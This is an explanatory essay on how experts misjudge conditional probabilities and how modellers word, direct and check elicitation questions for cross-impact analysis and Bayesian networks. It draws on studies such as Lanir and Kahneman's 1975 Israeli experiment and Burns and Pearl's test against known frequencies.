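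Asking how probable it is that both events occur also avoids the word "given". This question has no direction, and its answer, combined with each event's own probability, fixes both conditional probabilities. Moskowitz and Wallenius (1984), in *Conditional Versus Joint Probability Assessments*, found that joint judgements, like conditional ones, were often inconsistent. A joint probability table reduced inconsistency in both. Misreading "given" therefore cannot explain all of people's difficulties. The forecasters who overestimated the probability of an invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break had a similar problem with joint probabilities.

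A set of judgements can be incoherent even if the judgements about each pair of events are coherent. Suppose three events each have a probability of 50%, and each has a probability of 10% given either of the others. Any two of these events can satisfy the rules of probability, but all three together cannot. In 100 possible futures, the three events would occur 150 times in total, and each pair would occur together in only 5 futures. The events would therefore have to be spread over at least 135 different futures, which is more than the 100 available.

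Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out requirements for a coherent set of probabilities. They concluded that the method had too many probability problems to be used as a quantitative technique in its existing form, though they recommended it for stimulating discussion and thought some of its results could serve as a rough guide. In place of the simulation, they proposed calculating limits on the probability that several events all occur, or that none does. For example, if three events each have a probability of 80%, each is absent from 20% of futures, so at most 60% of futures can be missing one or more of them, and all three must occur in at least 40%. These limits may be wide, but they do not depend on the order in which a program picks the events.

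Moskowitz and Sarin argue that experts need to judge only single events and pairs, because those judgements leave little room for the probabilities of larger combinations to vary. This may often be true, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose three events each have a probability of 50%, and learning about any one does not change the probability of either of the others. The probability of the third given both of the first two can still be anything from 0% to 100%. Gordon also warns that important interactions may involve three or more events, although asking about them all would greatly increase the work.

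Some evidence favours asking for conditional probabilities. Gordon said they had not been proved more accurate than direct estimates of how likely an event is. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* later tested this with graduate business students, who answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Estimates calculated from the students' conditional judgements were more accurate than their direct estimates, and changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. But these questions had settled answers, so the result may not apply when experts imagine one future event bringing about another.

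### The Israeli experiment

In early 1975, while the United States was mediating between Israel and Egypt, Israel's foreign minister wanted to know what would follow if the talks succeeded or failed. Zvi Lanir, who led a new research centre in the foreign ministry, designed a study with Daniel Kahneman. Their work was classified at the time, but they later described it in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006).

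The researchers collected the same kind of judgement that a cross-impact simulation requires, though they did not use one. They defined five possible outcomes of the talks. One was success, three were failures for which the Americans blamed Egyptian or Israeli demands, and in the fifth the United States gave up early without blaming anyone. They also listed 22 events that might seriously worry a national leader, such as war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan or expulsion from the United Nations. They had to define each event clearly enough that someone who could see the future would know whether it had happened.

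Nineteen people judged how likely each event was to happen by the end of 1975 under the different outcomes. They included intelligence analysts, academic experts and ministry staff who did not work on the issue. Graduate students who understood probability interviewed them for about three hours each and answered questions about conditional probability. Respondents expressed each probability by choosing between a bet on the event and a bet on a wheel of fortune.

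The instructions for another part of the interview explicitly encouraged an evidential reading. Respondents who thought an outcome of the talks very unlikely were to treat its occurrence as a sign that their current view was probably wrong and needed revision.

On average, respondents judged that 12 of the 22 events did not depend on the talks. Seven depended on whether the talks succeeded, but not on how they failed. The other three depended on how they failed, especially on whether the Americans blamed Israel. The most important predicted consequence of failure was a higher risk of war.

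When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report decades later, they noticed that respondents had connected the talks with war but not with changes of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. War would make fragile regimes more likely to fall, so if failed talks made war more likely, they should also have made regime change more likely. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had judged only the talks' direct causal effect on each event and had "answered a question they had not been asked". They explained this as attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question unknowingly answers an easier, related one.

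The respondents seem to have left out the indirect effects of the talks, much as people in Fernbach's experiments left out other causes. This error differs from simply reading "given" causally. An expert who gave a correct intervention probability would have included these effects, because deliberately wrecking the talks would also make war more likely and so endanger the regimes.

The missing effect may have been small, though. The report gave an increase of about 10 percentage points in the probability of war with Syria if the talks failed. If such a war would raise the risk of a regime falling from 10% to 40%, the failure of the talks would raise that risk by 0.10 × 30, or 3 percentage points. Someone giving rough estimates might reasonably treat this as no change, and Lanir and Kahneman considered the respondents' numbers too close to 50% to take literally. A greater risk of war on several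 fronts could make the effect larger, but the pattern would be stronger evidence if the respondents had also stated how much war would endanger each regime.

Five of the 22 events began with the words "in case of war"; one was a Soviet nuclear threat. Respondents thought that the talks made almost no difference to these events. This is reasonable, because the talks would affect them by changing the chance of war, and the questions already assume that war has happened.

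The three groups of respondents did not differ systematically, even though the intelligence analysts had access to secret information. With only 19 people, the study could have missed small or moderate differences. It is still rare evidence that people with relevant expertise, careful instructions and someone to answer their questions can have trouble judging conditional probabilities of real events.

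The mistakes may have had little effect on policy, because the report's readers paid little attention to the numbers. The ministry's director-general dismissed a 10% increase in the probability of war as a small difference. The minister said that a few surprising judgements and arguments had made him think more deeply. Lanir and Kahneman still believe that unexpected changes in experts' answers can be informative even when the probabilities are badly flawed.

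### Do cross-impacts have to be conditional probabilities?

A forecaster could reply that cross-impacts are supposed to describe causal effects, so it does not matter if they contradict one another as conditional probabilities. Gordon himself says that one strength of the method is that it draws attention to chains of causes. Roponen and Salo note that many early versions of the method and their successors estimate probabilities by considering causal relations, even when they do not specify the order of events. If cross-impacts are read causally, more plastics can make government intervention more likely while intervention makes more plastics less likely.

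This defence explains the contradictions in Gordon's table, but not the answers of the expert who gave probabilities of 80% for A, 30% for B and 70% for B given A. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. A occurs in 80 of them, and bringing A about would change nothing in those. B occurs in at least 10 and at most 30 of those 80. If A were brought about in the other 20, B might occur in anywhere from none to all of them, so the intervention probability must be between 10% and 50%. An answer of 70% is impossible on either reading, unless the expert's 30% left out the influence of A.

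A causal table also suits only one of the two uses Gordon suggests for the completed table, which are studying new policies and studying the unexpected occurrence of an event. Causal effects can be used to study a policy that would bring the event about, but updating a forecast on news of the event requires conditional probabilities.

Ahti Salo and colleagues chose the evidential reading and defined cross-impacts accordingly. In the version that Roponen and Salo describe, the expert states how many times more likely A becomes once B is known to occur:

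C = P(A|B) / P(A)

The definition applies regardless of which event comes first. Roponen and Salo chose a ratio partly because research suggests that people judge relative sizes better than absolute numbers.

If one event multiplies the probability of another by some number, the second must multiply the probability of the first by the same number, as with the ratios to the base rates in the mammogram problem. In Gordon's example, plastics multiply the probability of intervention by 1.5, but intervention multiplies the probability of plastics by 0.67, so at least one of these answers must change.

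Roponen and Salo then calculate a probability for every scenario by solving a series of optimisation problems. The method works even when the answers are not fully consistent, and unlike a random simulation, it always produces the same result from the same answers. It can also handle factors with more than two outcomes. Eleven factors with three outcomes each produce 177,147 scenarios, far too many for an expert to judge one by one. The researchers used the method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces, and built a Bayesian network from the results.

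A coherent set of scenarios can still rest on causal answers. The same multiplier applies in both directions, so a forecaster might ask for it only once and miss a contradiction that a second question would reveal. In the mercury problem, the usual answers imply a multiplier below 1 when the question is about deaths given the law, and above 1 when it is about the law given deaths. If the forecaster asks only one of these questions, the law will be a sign of fewer deaths in the model if it was the first question, and of more deaths if it was the second.

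## In which direction should an expert be asked?

A modeller who wants the probability of heart failure given swollen ankles can ask a doctor for it directly. Alternatively, the modeller can ask how common heart failure is and what proportion of patients with and without it have swollen ankles, then calculate the answer with Bayes' rule. With the second method, the doctor doesn't have to reason from symptom to disease.

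Both routes would give the same number if the doctor's answers were coherent, but people's answers often aren't. A modeller might prefer one direction because experts find its questions easier, answer them more accurately, or give answers that also hold for other groups of patients. Each reason needs its own evidence, because an expert can find a question easy and still answer it badly, and an answer that is accurate for one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's.

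### What early expert systems asked for

Expert systems are programs that store specialists' knowledge and use it to give advice. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on treating infections, used rules that led from evidence to a conclusion. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) points out that MYCIN required diagnostic judgements from its experts, while MEDAS, a system for diagnosing multiple disorders, required predictive ones.

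Each MYCIN rule also had a number called a certainty factor. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) emphasises that this number expresses a change in belief, not a probability. If a symptom raises the probability of a disease from 90% to 91%, P(disease|symptom) is high, but the symptom is weak evidence for the disease. An expert who gave the probability instead of the change would make the rule far too strong.

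INTERNIST-1, a system for internal medicine, stored a number for each direction between a disease and a finding. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (1991) explains that the "evoking strength" rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a doctor should consider the disease as the explanation of the finding. The "frequency" rated from 1 to 5 how often patients with the disease have the finding. The evoking strength is close to P(disease|finding) but not identical to it, because a patient can have a disease that does not explain the finding.

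*An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (1990) describes a Bayesian network that researchers later built from this knowledge. They converted the frequencies into probabilities of each finding given a disease, and took the base rates of diseases from the records of about 192,000 hospital patients. The network could then calculate diagnostic probabilities without the evoking strengths.

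### The case for asking from cause to effect

Shachter and Heckerman (1987), in *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition*, argued that experts should reason from causes to effects even when the finished system will reason from effects to causes. They had already made the argument in *A Backwards View for Assessment* (1986). They held that people are more comfortable judging probabilities in the causal direction, which in medicine usually runs from disease to symptom. The earlier paper cites only one source for that claim, a study of causal reasoning in medicine.

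Shachter and Heckerman's argument about the structure of the model doesn't depend on what experts find comfortable. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart and swollen ankles. Nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, can cause swollen ankles and frothy urine. The two diseases arise more or less independently. In a slightly simplified version of their network, an expert working from cause to effect supplies ten numbers: a base rate for each disease, two probabilities for an enlarged heart, two for frothy urine and four for swollen ankles.

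An expert working from effect to cause would have to judge the probability of each disease under each of the eight combinations of the three findings. Those 16 numbers still would not show how often patients have both diseases. The judgements are also harder to think through. For example, frothy urine suggests kidney disease, which would explain the swollen ankles and so make heart failure less likely, even though frothy urine is not a symptom of heart failure.

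Including kidney disease in the model also makes the predictive question easier. Without it, an expert judging how often patients with heart failure have swollen ankles would have to allow mentally for those who also have kidney disease. Including other causes should help experts who tend to neglect them when predicting an effect, but only with the causes the modeller has included.

Asking in the causal direction also offers some protection against a causal reading. If the network includes every common cause, the causal and conditional readings give the same number for every table entry. In the diagnostic direction, a causal reading would give only the base rate of the cause, as in Pearl's example of smoke and fire.

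### A test against known frequencies

Burns and Pearl had already tested whether people are more accurate when they judge from cause to effect. They began by asking 107 engineering undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves. The answers supplied the true frequencies. The questions formed 12 pairs, each consisting of a possible cause and its effect, with three pairs for each of four types of link:

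| Type of link | Example of a cause | Example of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Mother has blue eyes | Student has blue eyes |
| Training | Took music lessons as a child | Plays an instrument now |
| Habit | Went to church regularly in high school | Goes to church regularly now |
| Self-interest | Has difficulty paying for college | Favours more financial aid, even if classes become larger |

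Burns and Pearl then recruited 58 graduate students to estimate proportions among the undergraduates, and paid them according to their accuracy. Each graduate student worked in the causal direction for either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered pairs, and in the diagnostic direction for the others. In the causal direction, for example, they estimated how many undergraduates had a blue-eyed mother, what proportion of those had blue eyes themselves, and what proportion of the rest did. In the diagnostic direction, they estimated how many undergraduates had blue eyes, what proportion of those had a blue-eyed mother, and what proportion of the rest did.

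Bayes' rule converts either set of three estimates into the other. Burns and Pearl could therefore compare people's direct estimates of a proportion with estimates of the same proportion calculated from other people's answers in the opposite direction. They measured the error of each estimate by squaring its difference from the true proportion.

The 12 pairs had four conditional probabilities each, giving 48 comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in nine of these, with predictive judgements better in six and diagnostic ones in three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant differences in 48 comparisons, so direction probably mattered for some pairs. But a split of six to three is poor evidence of a general advantage, since nine coin tosses come out at least that unevenly about half the time. Direct estimates were better in four of the nine cases and calculated ones in five,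 so calculation had no clear benefit either.

The better direction seemed to depend on the topic. Predictive judgements did better on all four probabilities about music lessons and playing an instrument, while diagnostic judgements did better on all four about typing lessons and typing speed.

Burns and Pearl had expected causal reasoning to be more natural, and were surprised to find so little evidence that it was. The averages for each type of link gave their expectation some support, since predictive judgements led to more accurate figures for both P(effect|cause) and P(cause|effect) in all four types. But predictive judgements had no consistent advantage for probabilities that involved the absence of the cause or the effect, including P(effect|no cause), which is needed to reverse a predictive judgement. Burns and Pearl concluded that modellers should not force an expert's diagnostic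 knowledge into a causal form if that makes the questions harder.

The experiment is a limited guide to consulting experts. The graduate students were judging everyday facts about other students, whereas a doctor draws on training and years of cases. Only about 29 people estimated each pair in each direction, so the study could have missed small differences. Some of the true proportions may also have been based on very few people. If 10 of the undergraduates were married, for example, one forgotten ring would change the proportion of married students wearing a wedding ring by 10 percentage points.

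The questions were also hard to read causally, because they asked what proportion of a defined group had given a certain answer. The results therefore show how accurately people judge frequencies when the question is clear. Direction could still matter when an expert hears "the probability of the disease given the symptom" and has to work out what it means.

### Evidence from specialists

The developers of Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, asked one expert pathologist to judge both how often a disease produces a finding and how strongly a finding suggests a disease (its "evoking strength"). *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) reports that the pathologist repeatedly insisted that the first kind of judgement was much more reliable. The developers eventually replaced his evoking strengths with figures calculated with Bayes' rule.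 He also found it much harder to judge how many times more common a finding is with a disease than without it. This is good evidence of what one expert found easier, but nobody checked his numbers against patients' records.

Other specialists prefer the diagnostic direction. Scheiterer, Obradovic and Tresp, at Siemens, found in *Tailored-to-fit Bayesian Network Modeling of Expert Diagnostic Knowledge* that troubleshooters readily estimate the probability of a fault given a symptom, because they work back from an alarm to its cause. Schocken (1988), in *Ratio-Scale Elicitation of Degrees of Belief*, suggests that the better direction depends on which group the expert has seen more of. For example, a heart specialist who has seen more heart patients than smokers can better judge how many heart patients smoke than how many smokers develop heart disease.

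In *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System*, Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (1989) measured the accuracy of specialists' predictive judgements. Three children's heart specialists agreed on 999 probabilities of findings in newborn babies with one of 27 heart diseases, and the researchers compared these with records of 200 babies. The specialists expected 30% to 40% of babies with an underdeveloped left side of the heart to make grunting sounds, and 7 of 19 did. Of the 297 findings they gave a probability between 41% and 50%, 44% occurred.

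The specialists were less reliable when they were certain. They gave a probability of zero to 3,210 findings, of which 74 (2.3%) occurred. Even a few such errors matter because, under Bayes' rule, observing a finding that was given zero probability rules out the disease, however strongly other evidence supports it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed treating each zero as a range from 0% to 4%. Some of the errors may have come from the records, which included findings other doctors had reported by telephone. The specialists did not make diagnostic judgements, so the study cannot show which direction they would have judged more accurately.

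Doctors look much worse in surveys that ask them directly for the probability of a diagnosis. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) reports a survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, who gave probabilities far above those from research, as did the American practitioners surveyed by Morgan and colleagues. For a woman who had not yet had a mammogram, the Istanbul doctors' median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 10%, compared with a research figure of 0.2%. These results are a reason to take base rates from records when they exist. They don't show that doctors should judge in the other direction, because Bayes' rule would then require a base rate too.

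Elkin, Schlegel and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared two kinds of expert judgement, evoking strength and specificity, in a program for diagnosing knee pain. Specificity is the proportion of people without a disease who lack the finding. One version of the program ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48% of 469 cases when it used specificity and in 41% when it used evoking strength. In another version, the two methods tied at 43%.

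The clinicians found specificity easier to judge, but it is unclear which probability they were judging. Elkin and colleagues give the standard formula for specificity but also define it as how often a patient with the finding has the diagnosis, which is P(disease|finding). We therefore can't tell from this study which direction gives more accurate judgements, though it shows how easily specialists can confuse the two.

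### How errors carry through Bayes' rule

A small mistake in a predictive judgement can become a large one when a computer reverses it. Suppose 10% of patients have disease X. Symptom Y occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. Then

P(X|Y) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%

The table shows what happens if the expert overestimates one of these figures by 10 percentage points.

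| Figure that the expert overestimates | Correct value | Expert's value | Calculated P(X\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47% |
| P(Y\|X) | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| P(Y\|not X) | 10% | 20% | 31% |
| P(X) | 10% | 20% | 67% |

The calculation depends on ratios, so errors in small probabilities matter most. Raising 10% to 20% doubles it, while raising 80% to 90% is a small relative change. Doubling P(Y|not X) halves the odds of the disease given the symptom, from 0.89 to 0.44. An expert who can judge P(X|Y) directly to within 10 points would therefore do better than one who makes this error.

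The figures for the symptom are the same as those for a positive mammogram in Eddy's problem. If a modeller used the Istanbul doctors' 10% as the base rate of breast cancer, the network would give a 47% probability of cancer after a positive result. With the research figure of 0.2%, it would give 1.6%.

Predictions are less sensitive to a wrong base rate. In the example, raising P(X) from 10% to 20% raises the probability of the symptom by only 7 points, from 17% to 24%. Henrion (1987) proves in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* that an error in the probability of a cause never produces a larger error in the probability of its effect, if the expert has judged the link between them correctly.

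Henrion contrasts this with a diagnosis from a network about diseased apple trees. Weather records made it 95% probable that cold had damaged trees in the region, but nobody had reported any. The expert judged that there would be no reports in 2.5% of cases with damage and 95% of cases without it, which reduced the probability of damage to 33%. If the expert had said 10% instead of 2.5%, the result would have been 67%. The result was so sensitive to this judgement because the weather and the lack of reports supported opposite conclusions.

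When several findings agree, the same kind of error may matter little. If a patient has three symptoms like Y, which occur independently of one another both in people with the disease and in people without it, the probability of the disease is 98%. If the expert's estimate of the false-positive rate is double the true rate for all three, the calculated probability is still 88%. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (1996) likewise reports that diagnosis with Bayesian networks was surprisingly robust to imprecise numbers. Modellers can therefore concentrate on rare findings and on cases where the evidence conflicts.

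### Answers that hold for other patients

Shachter and Heckerman also argue that a disease often produces its symptoms at about the same rate in different patients, while its base rate varies with age, occupation and climate. For a patient with symptom Y, the probability of disease X is 7.5% where 1% of people have the disease, as in Eddy's problem, and 77% where 30% do. A specialist's direct estimate of this probability may be right for a hospital clinic but far too high for a family doctor's patients. If the specialist has supplied predictive judgements, the modeller can adapt the network by changing only the base rate.

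Predictive probabilities can vary between populations too. Patients at a specialist clinic may have more severe disease and so more symptoms, and other causes of those symptoms may be more common there. Suppose heart failure alone has a 70% chance of making a patient's ankles swell. If other causes make ankles swell in 10% of patients, then by the noisy-OR rule 73% of patients with heart failure will have swollen ankles, compared with 10% of those without it. If other causes do so in 40% of patients, the figures are 82% and 40%. A network that includes the other causes can allow for this variation.

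The argument from stability applies even if experts are equally accurate in both directions, as Burns and Pearl's results suggest they may be. It favours predictive questions for a model that people will use in several places. It matters much less for a model of a single clinic whose specialists know how often patients there with a given symptom have a particular disease.

### Using answers in both directions

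A modeller can use experts' knowledge in whichever direction they can state it. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, accept any statement about probabilities an expert is willing to make. They list every combination of the variables' values and treat each statement as a restriction on the probabilities of those combinations. For example, if an expert says that 40% of people with HIV have shared needles, the combinations with both HIV and needle-sharing must account for 40% of the total probability of the combinations with HIV.

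If no set of probabilities satisfies all the statements, the expert's statements are inconsistent. Usually many sets do, and Druzdzel and van der Gaag work out a range for each number the network needs by treating all those sets as equally likely. The method is limited by having to list every combination of the variables' values, since 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations.

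The Siemens method is more selective about what it asks experts. Scheiterer and colleagues found that experts can readily estimate how common each fault is, how often a symptom occurs with exactly one fault or with none, how common the symptom is overall, and how probable each fault is given the symptom (the diagnostic judgements). Experts have trouble judging how often the symptom occurs with several faults at once, because they rarely see such cases. The method leaves these numbers open and chooses values that make the model match the experts' diagnostic judgements as closely as possible. For a symptom with many possible causes, it groups the faults in threes, so that each group has about as many open numbers as diagnostic judgements to match.

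An invented example shows how much this can achieve. Of 1,000 machines, 80 have only a blocked filter, 180 have only a worn belt, 20 have both faults and 720 have neither. A warning light comes on in 80% of the machines with only a blocked filter, 50% of those with only a worn belt and 5% of those with neither. Those three groups include 190 machines with the light on, 64 of which have a blocked filter. The number of machines with both faults that have the light on is unknown. If none do, the probability of a blocked filter given the light is 64 out of 190, or 34%. If all 20 do, it is 84 out of 210, or 40%.

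If the troubleshooter says 38%, the model can match this answer without changing any of the others, but no value of the open number will produce 60%. Scheiterer and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the predictive judgements and base rates can also change slightly. That brings the model closer to the diagnostic answer, but it treats the disagreement as imprecision. If the troubleshooter has misunderstood a question, the adjustment will spread the mistake to numbers that were correct.

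## How should the question be worded and the answer checked?

A modeller can't correct an answer to the wrong question afterwards, so they have to prevent the misunderstanding or catch it during the interview. Researchers have developed many techniques for questioning experts but tested them mainly for speed, accuracy and consistency. Those tests rarely show whether an expert has read "given A" causally.

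### One table entry from start to finish

Renooij divides elicitation into five stages: choosing and motivating an expert, training the expert, preparing the questions, holding the interviews and verifying the answers. An invented example illustrates the last three. A vet is helping to build a Bayesian network about respiratory disease on pig farms. One table entry is the probability that pigs are coughing, given that the farmer is treating them with antibiotics.

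Farmers give antibiotics to pigs that are already ill, and ill pigs cough, so earlier illness causes both treatment and coughing. Visiting vets rarely know how ill the pigs were last week, so the modeller has left earlier illness out of the network. The correct number for this entry therefore depends on whether it is read causally or evidentially.

The modeller first agrees with the vet on what the words mean. "Coughing" could refer to one pig or the whole herd, and "treating" could mean today or sometime this year. They decide that a farm has coughing pigs if the vet hears at least three coughs during a ten-minute visit, and uses antibiotics if any pig received them in the previous seven days. Specifying the times prevents the confusion in the alarm problem, where people could imagine the two events in either order.

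The modeller then words the condition as a group of cases: "Of 100 farms that have used antibiotics in the past seven days, on how many would you hear coughing, whatever the cause?" Farmers in this group have already given the antibiotics, for whatever reasons they usually do. The modeller includes "whatever the cause" to remind the vet to count coughing unrelated to the illness under treatment. The vet marks the answer on a line from 0 to 100, and the modeller reads off 30%.

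To check this answer, the modeller needs three more answers from the vet. The vet estimates that 20% of farms have used antibiotics in the past week and that 10% have coughing pigs. The modeller then asks the reverse question, "Of 100 farms where you hear coughing, how many have used antibiotics in the past seven days?" The vet says 40.

These answers conflict. Out of 1,000 farms, the first implies that 60 both use antibiotics and have coughing pigs (30% of 200), while the reverse answer implies 40 (40% of 100). The vet could remove the conflict by lowering the 30% to 20%, by raising the 40% to 60%, or by raising the share of farms with coughing pigs from 10% to 15%. All three changes work equally well arithmetically. If the vet realises that the 10% came from memories of summer visits, and that 15% is a better figure for the whole year, then using 15% makes both answers imply 60 farms.

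Ranges can make this easier. In Druzdzel and van der Gaag's method, each statement restricts the possible probabilities. If the vet had kept the 10% but answered "20% to 35%" and "35% to 50%", the first range would allow 40 to 70 farms with both features and the second 35 to 50. Only 40 to 50 farms would fit both ranges, so the probability of coughing given antibiotics would be between 20% and 25%.

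The next table sets a causal wording of the same entry beside the frequency wording. It uses the revised figure of 15% for coughing.

| | Frequency wording | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Of 100 farms that have used antibiotics in the past seven days, on how many would you hear coughing? | If a farmer gives antibiotics, how likely are you to hear coughing a week later? |
| Answer | 30% | 5% |
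| Reverse question | Of 100 farms where you hear coughing, how many have used antibiotics in the past seven days? | If pigs are coughing, how likely is the farmer to give them antibiotics? |
| Answer | 40% | 60% |
| Farms with both, out of 1,000, implied by each answer | 60 and 60 | 10 and 90 |

Both causal answers may correctly describe what antibiotics do and how farmers behave. But as conditional probabilities they break the symmetry rule, because the first puts coughing below its base rate of 15% and the second puts antibiotics above their base rate of 20%. Asking the reverse question reveals the problem here because treatment reduces coughing, while coughing prompts treatment.

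Asking for the conditional probability in both directions and checking that the answers are consistent would not expose a causal reading of the barometer example, where the needle falls on 20% of days and storms occur on 19%. An expert who reads both questions causally will answer 19% for a storm given a falling needle and 20% for a falling needle given a storm, because neither event affects the other. Both answers imply that the two events occur together on 38 days in 1,000, but the true number is 136.

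Asking the expert to compare two observed groups might catch both mistakes. The modeller could ask whether the vet hears coughing more often on farms that use antibiotics or on farms that don't, and whether storms are more common on days when the needle falls or on other days. If the vet answers "on farms that use antibiotics" but has given a probability below the base rate, the modeller can ask why the two answers conflict.

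The evidence for these techniques concerns errors other than causal reading. Renooij cites the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who argue that counting cases reduces base-rate neglect, overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. Studies that asked for conditional probabilities in both directions, such as Moskowitz and Sarin's, measured how consistent the answers were. As the barometer answers show, an expert could become more consistent and still read the probabilities just as causally.

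### Which answers deserve a second question?

A modeller with a thousand entries to fill cannot ask four questions about each. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, propose starting with rough answers and varying each one over a plausible range to see how much the network's output changes. The modeller then asks the expert to refine the numbers that affect the output most, and repeats the process until further improvement is not worth the effort.

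In a made-up medical example, a cancer spreads in 20% of patients. A brain tumour develops in 20% of those patients and in 5% of the others, which makes 8% overall. The rate among patients whose cancer spreads could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and varying it alone moves the overall rate from 5% to 14%. The rate among the other patients could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 25%, and varying it alone moves the overall rate from 4% to 24%. This second rate therefore deserves more attention, although its plausible range is narrower, because it applies to four times as many patients.

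This procedure deals with imprecision, so it can miss a misread question. A vet who has answered the causal question instead of the conditional one might give 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. If the output hardly changes within that range, the modeller will move on without discovering that the conditional probability is 30%.

### Words, numbers and scales

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) gives the most detailed account of how questions work in practice. One part of its network for cancer of the oesophagus needed about a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists. Standard methods, tried occasionally over more than a year, had failed.

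The doctors had trouble with mathematical notation. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks so that they looked neat. They couldn't picture 100 patients with a particular combination of features, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. Comparing bets took too long and sometimes meant imagining something distasteful, such as winning a holiday if a patient died.

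The researchers then wrote each question as a short description: consider a patient whose tumour has a certain shape and length, and say how likely it is to have grown to a certain depth. Beside each question they printed a separate vertical scale with both numbers and words:

| Number on the scale | Words near it |
|---|---|
| 100 | (almost) certain |
| 85 | probable |
| 75 | expected |
| 50 | fifty-fifty |
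| 25 | uncertain |
| 15 | improbable |
| 0 | (almost) impossible |

The researchers had chosen the words, originally in Dutch, by asking people which expressions they used, having others rank them, and measuring how far apart people thought the expressions were. The doctors still read "improbable" as 5% or less, because oncologists use it where other people would say "impossible", but they could use the numbers to show what they meant.

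With this method, the doctors gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour and finished in two months. They found it much easier than the earlier methods, although their practice with those may have helped. The researchers spent about ten hours preparing for each two-hour interview.

Van der Gaag and colleagues checked the network by entering the test results of 155 patients whose cancer stage was on record. The most probable of the six stages matched the record for 94 patients, or 61%. The records had gaps and inconsistencies, which may explain some of the mismatches. The researchers did not build a second network using differently worded questions, so the result does not show how much the wording contributed.

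The descriptions have one advantage in guarding against a causal reading. "Consider a patient with a tumour of this shape" presents the shape as a fact about the patient, not as something a doctor brings about. But experts are not asked for a count, so they could still answer by judging how strongly the shape affects the depth. The researchers did not test whether experts did this.

The doctors' shortcuts show how easily a comparison between groups can become a question about causal effects. They said that patients with ulcerating tumours were "10% worse off" for depth than patients with polyp-like tumours of the same length. After consulting them, the researchers took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth except the deepest would have been one level deeper if their tumour had been ulcerating. If the four depths, from shallowest to deepest, had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%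 and 10% for polyp-like tumours, the rule would give 36%, 31%, 21% and 12% for ulcerating ones.

The calculation always produces valid probabilities, but the table should contain the depths found among patients who have ulcerating tumours. Imagining the same patient with a different tumour shape gives the same answer only if patients with the two shapes do not differ in other ways. If aggressive cancers tend both to ulcerate and to grow deeper, imagining a change in shape alone will understate the difference in depth.

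### One Dutch expert and 38 others

A single expert often supplies all the probabilities for a network that people will use in many places. In *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues examined how much these probabilities depend on which expert gives them. Their network helps vets detect classical swine fever, a contagious viral disease of pigs, from the signs they see on a farm. One Dutch expert had provided all the network's probabilities, more than 1,100 in total.

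At meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland in 2006 and 2007, the researchers put some of the same questions to 38 pig specialists. They used written descriptions and the scale with words and numbers. The results for six probabilities were:

| Sign | Condition | Dutch expert | Average of the others | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks | Swine fever only | 29% | 58% | 15–95% |
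| Tear marks | Swine fever and a gut infection | 29% | 56% | 15–85% |
| Tear marks | Swine fever and a respiratory infection | 66% | 67% | 10–100% |
| Tear marks | Swine fever and both infections | 66% | 72% | 20–100% |
| Snivelling | Infected mucous membranes in the upper airways | 20% | 74% | 26–100% |
| Snivelling | No such infection | 1% | 30% | 5–96% |

The specialists disagreed widely about the numbers but much less about their order. The researchers expected the probability of tear marks to rise or stay the same from each row of the table to the next. Of the 29 specialists who gave all four numbers, 18 (62%) kept to that order. If they had put four different numbers in a random order, about 4% would have done so. For snivelling, 28 of 29 gave a higher probability with the infection than without it.

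The reasons for the disagreement are uncertain. The Dutch expert had worked on the network for over two years and could ask about anything unclear, while the others answered a few questions at a meeting. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, an earlier report of the study by Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, also mentions possible differences between countries in housing, feed and pigs' health.

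In one country, the average probability of tear marks with swine fever alone was only 21%, compared with 56% to 75% elsewhere. Judging from a recording, a poor translation may have led these specialists to judge how likely the sign was to be absent. But their averages for the four combinations rose in the expected order, from 21% to 43%. If they had judged absence, the averages should have fallen. The other explanation offered, that swine fever did not exist in their country and was hard to judge, does not conflict with this rise.

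The researchers had trained the Dutch expert to treat anything the question did not mention as unknown. A conditional probability requires this because it covers every case where the condition holds, whatever else is true. The other specialists heard the same instruction but may have assumed some standard situation instead. If they had assumed that every unmentioned disease was absent, though, their estimates should have been lower than the Dutch expert's, and on average they were higher.

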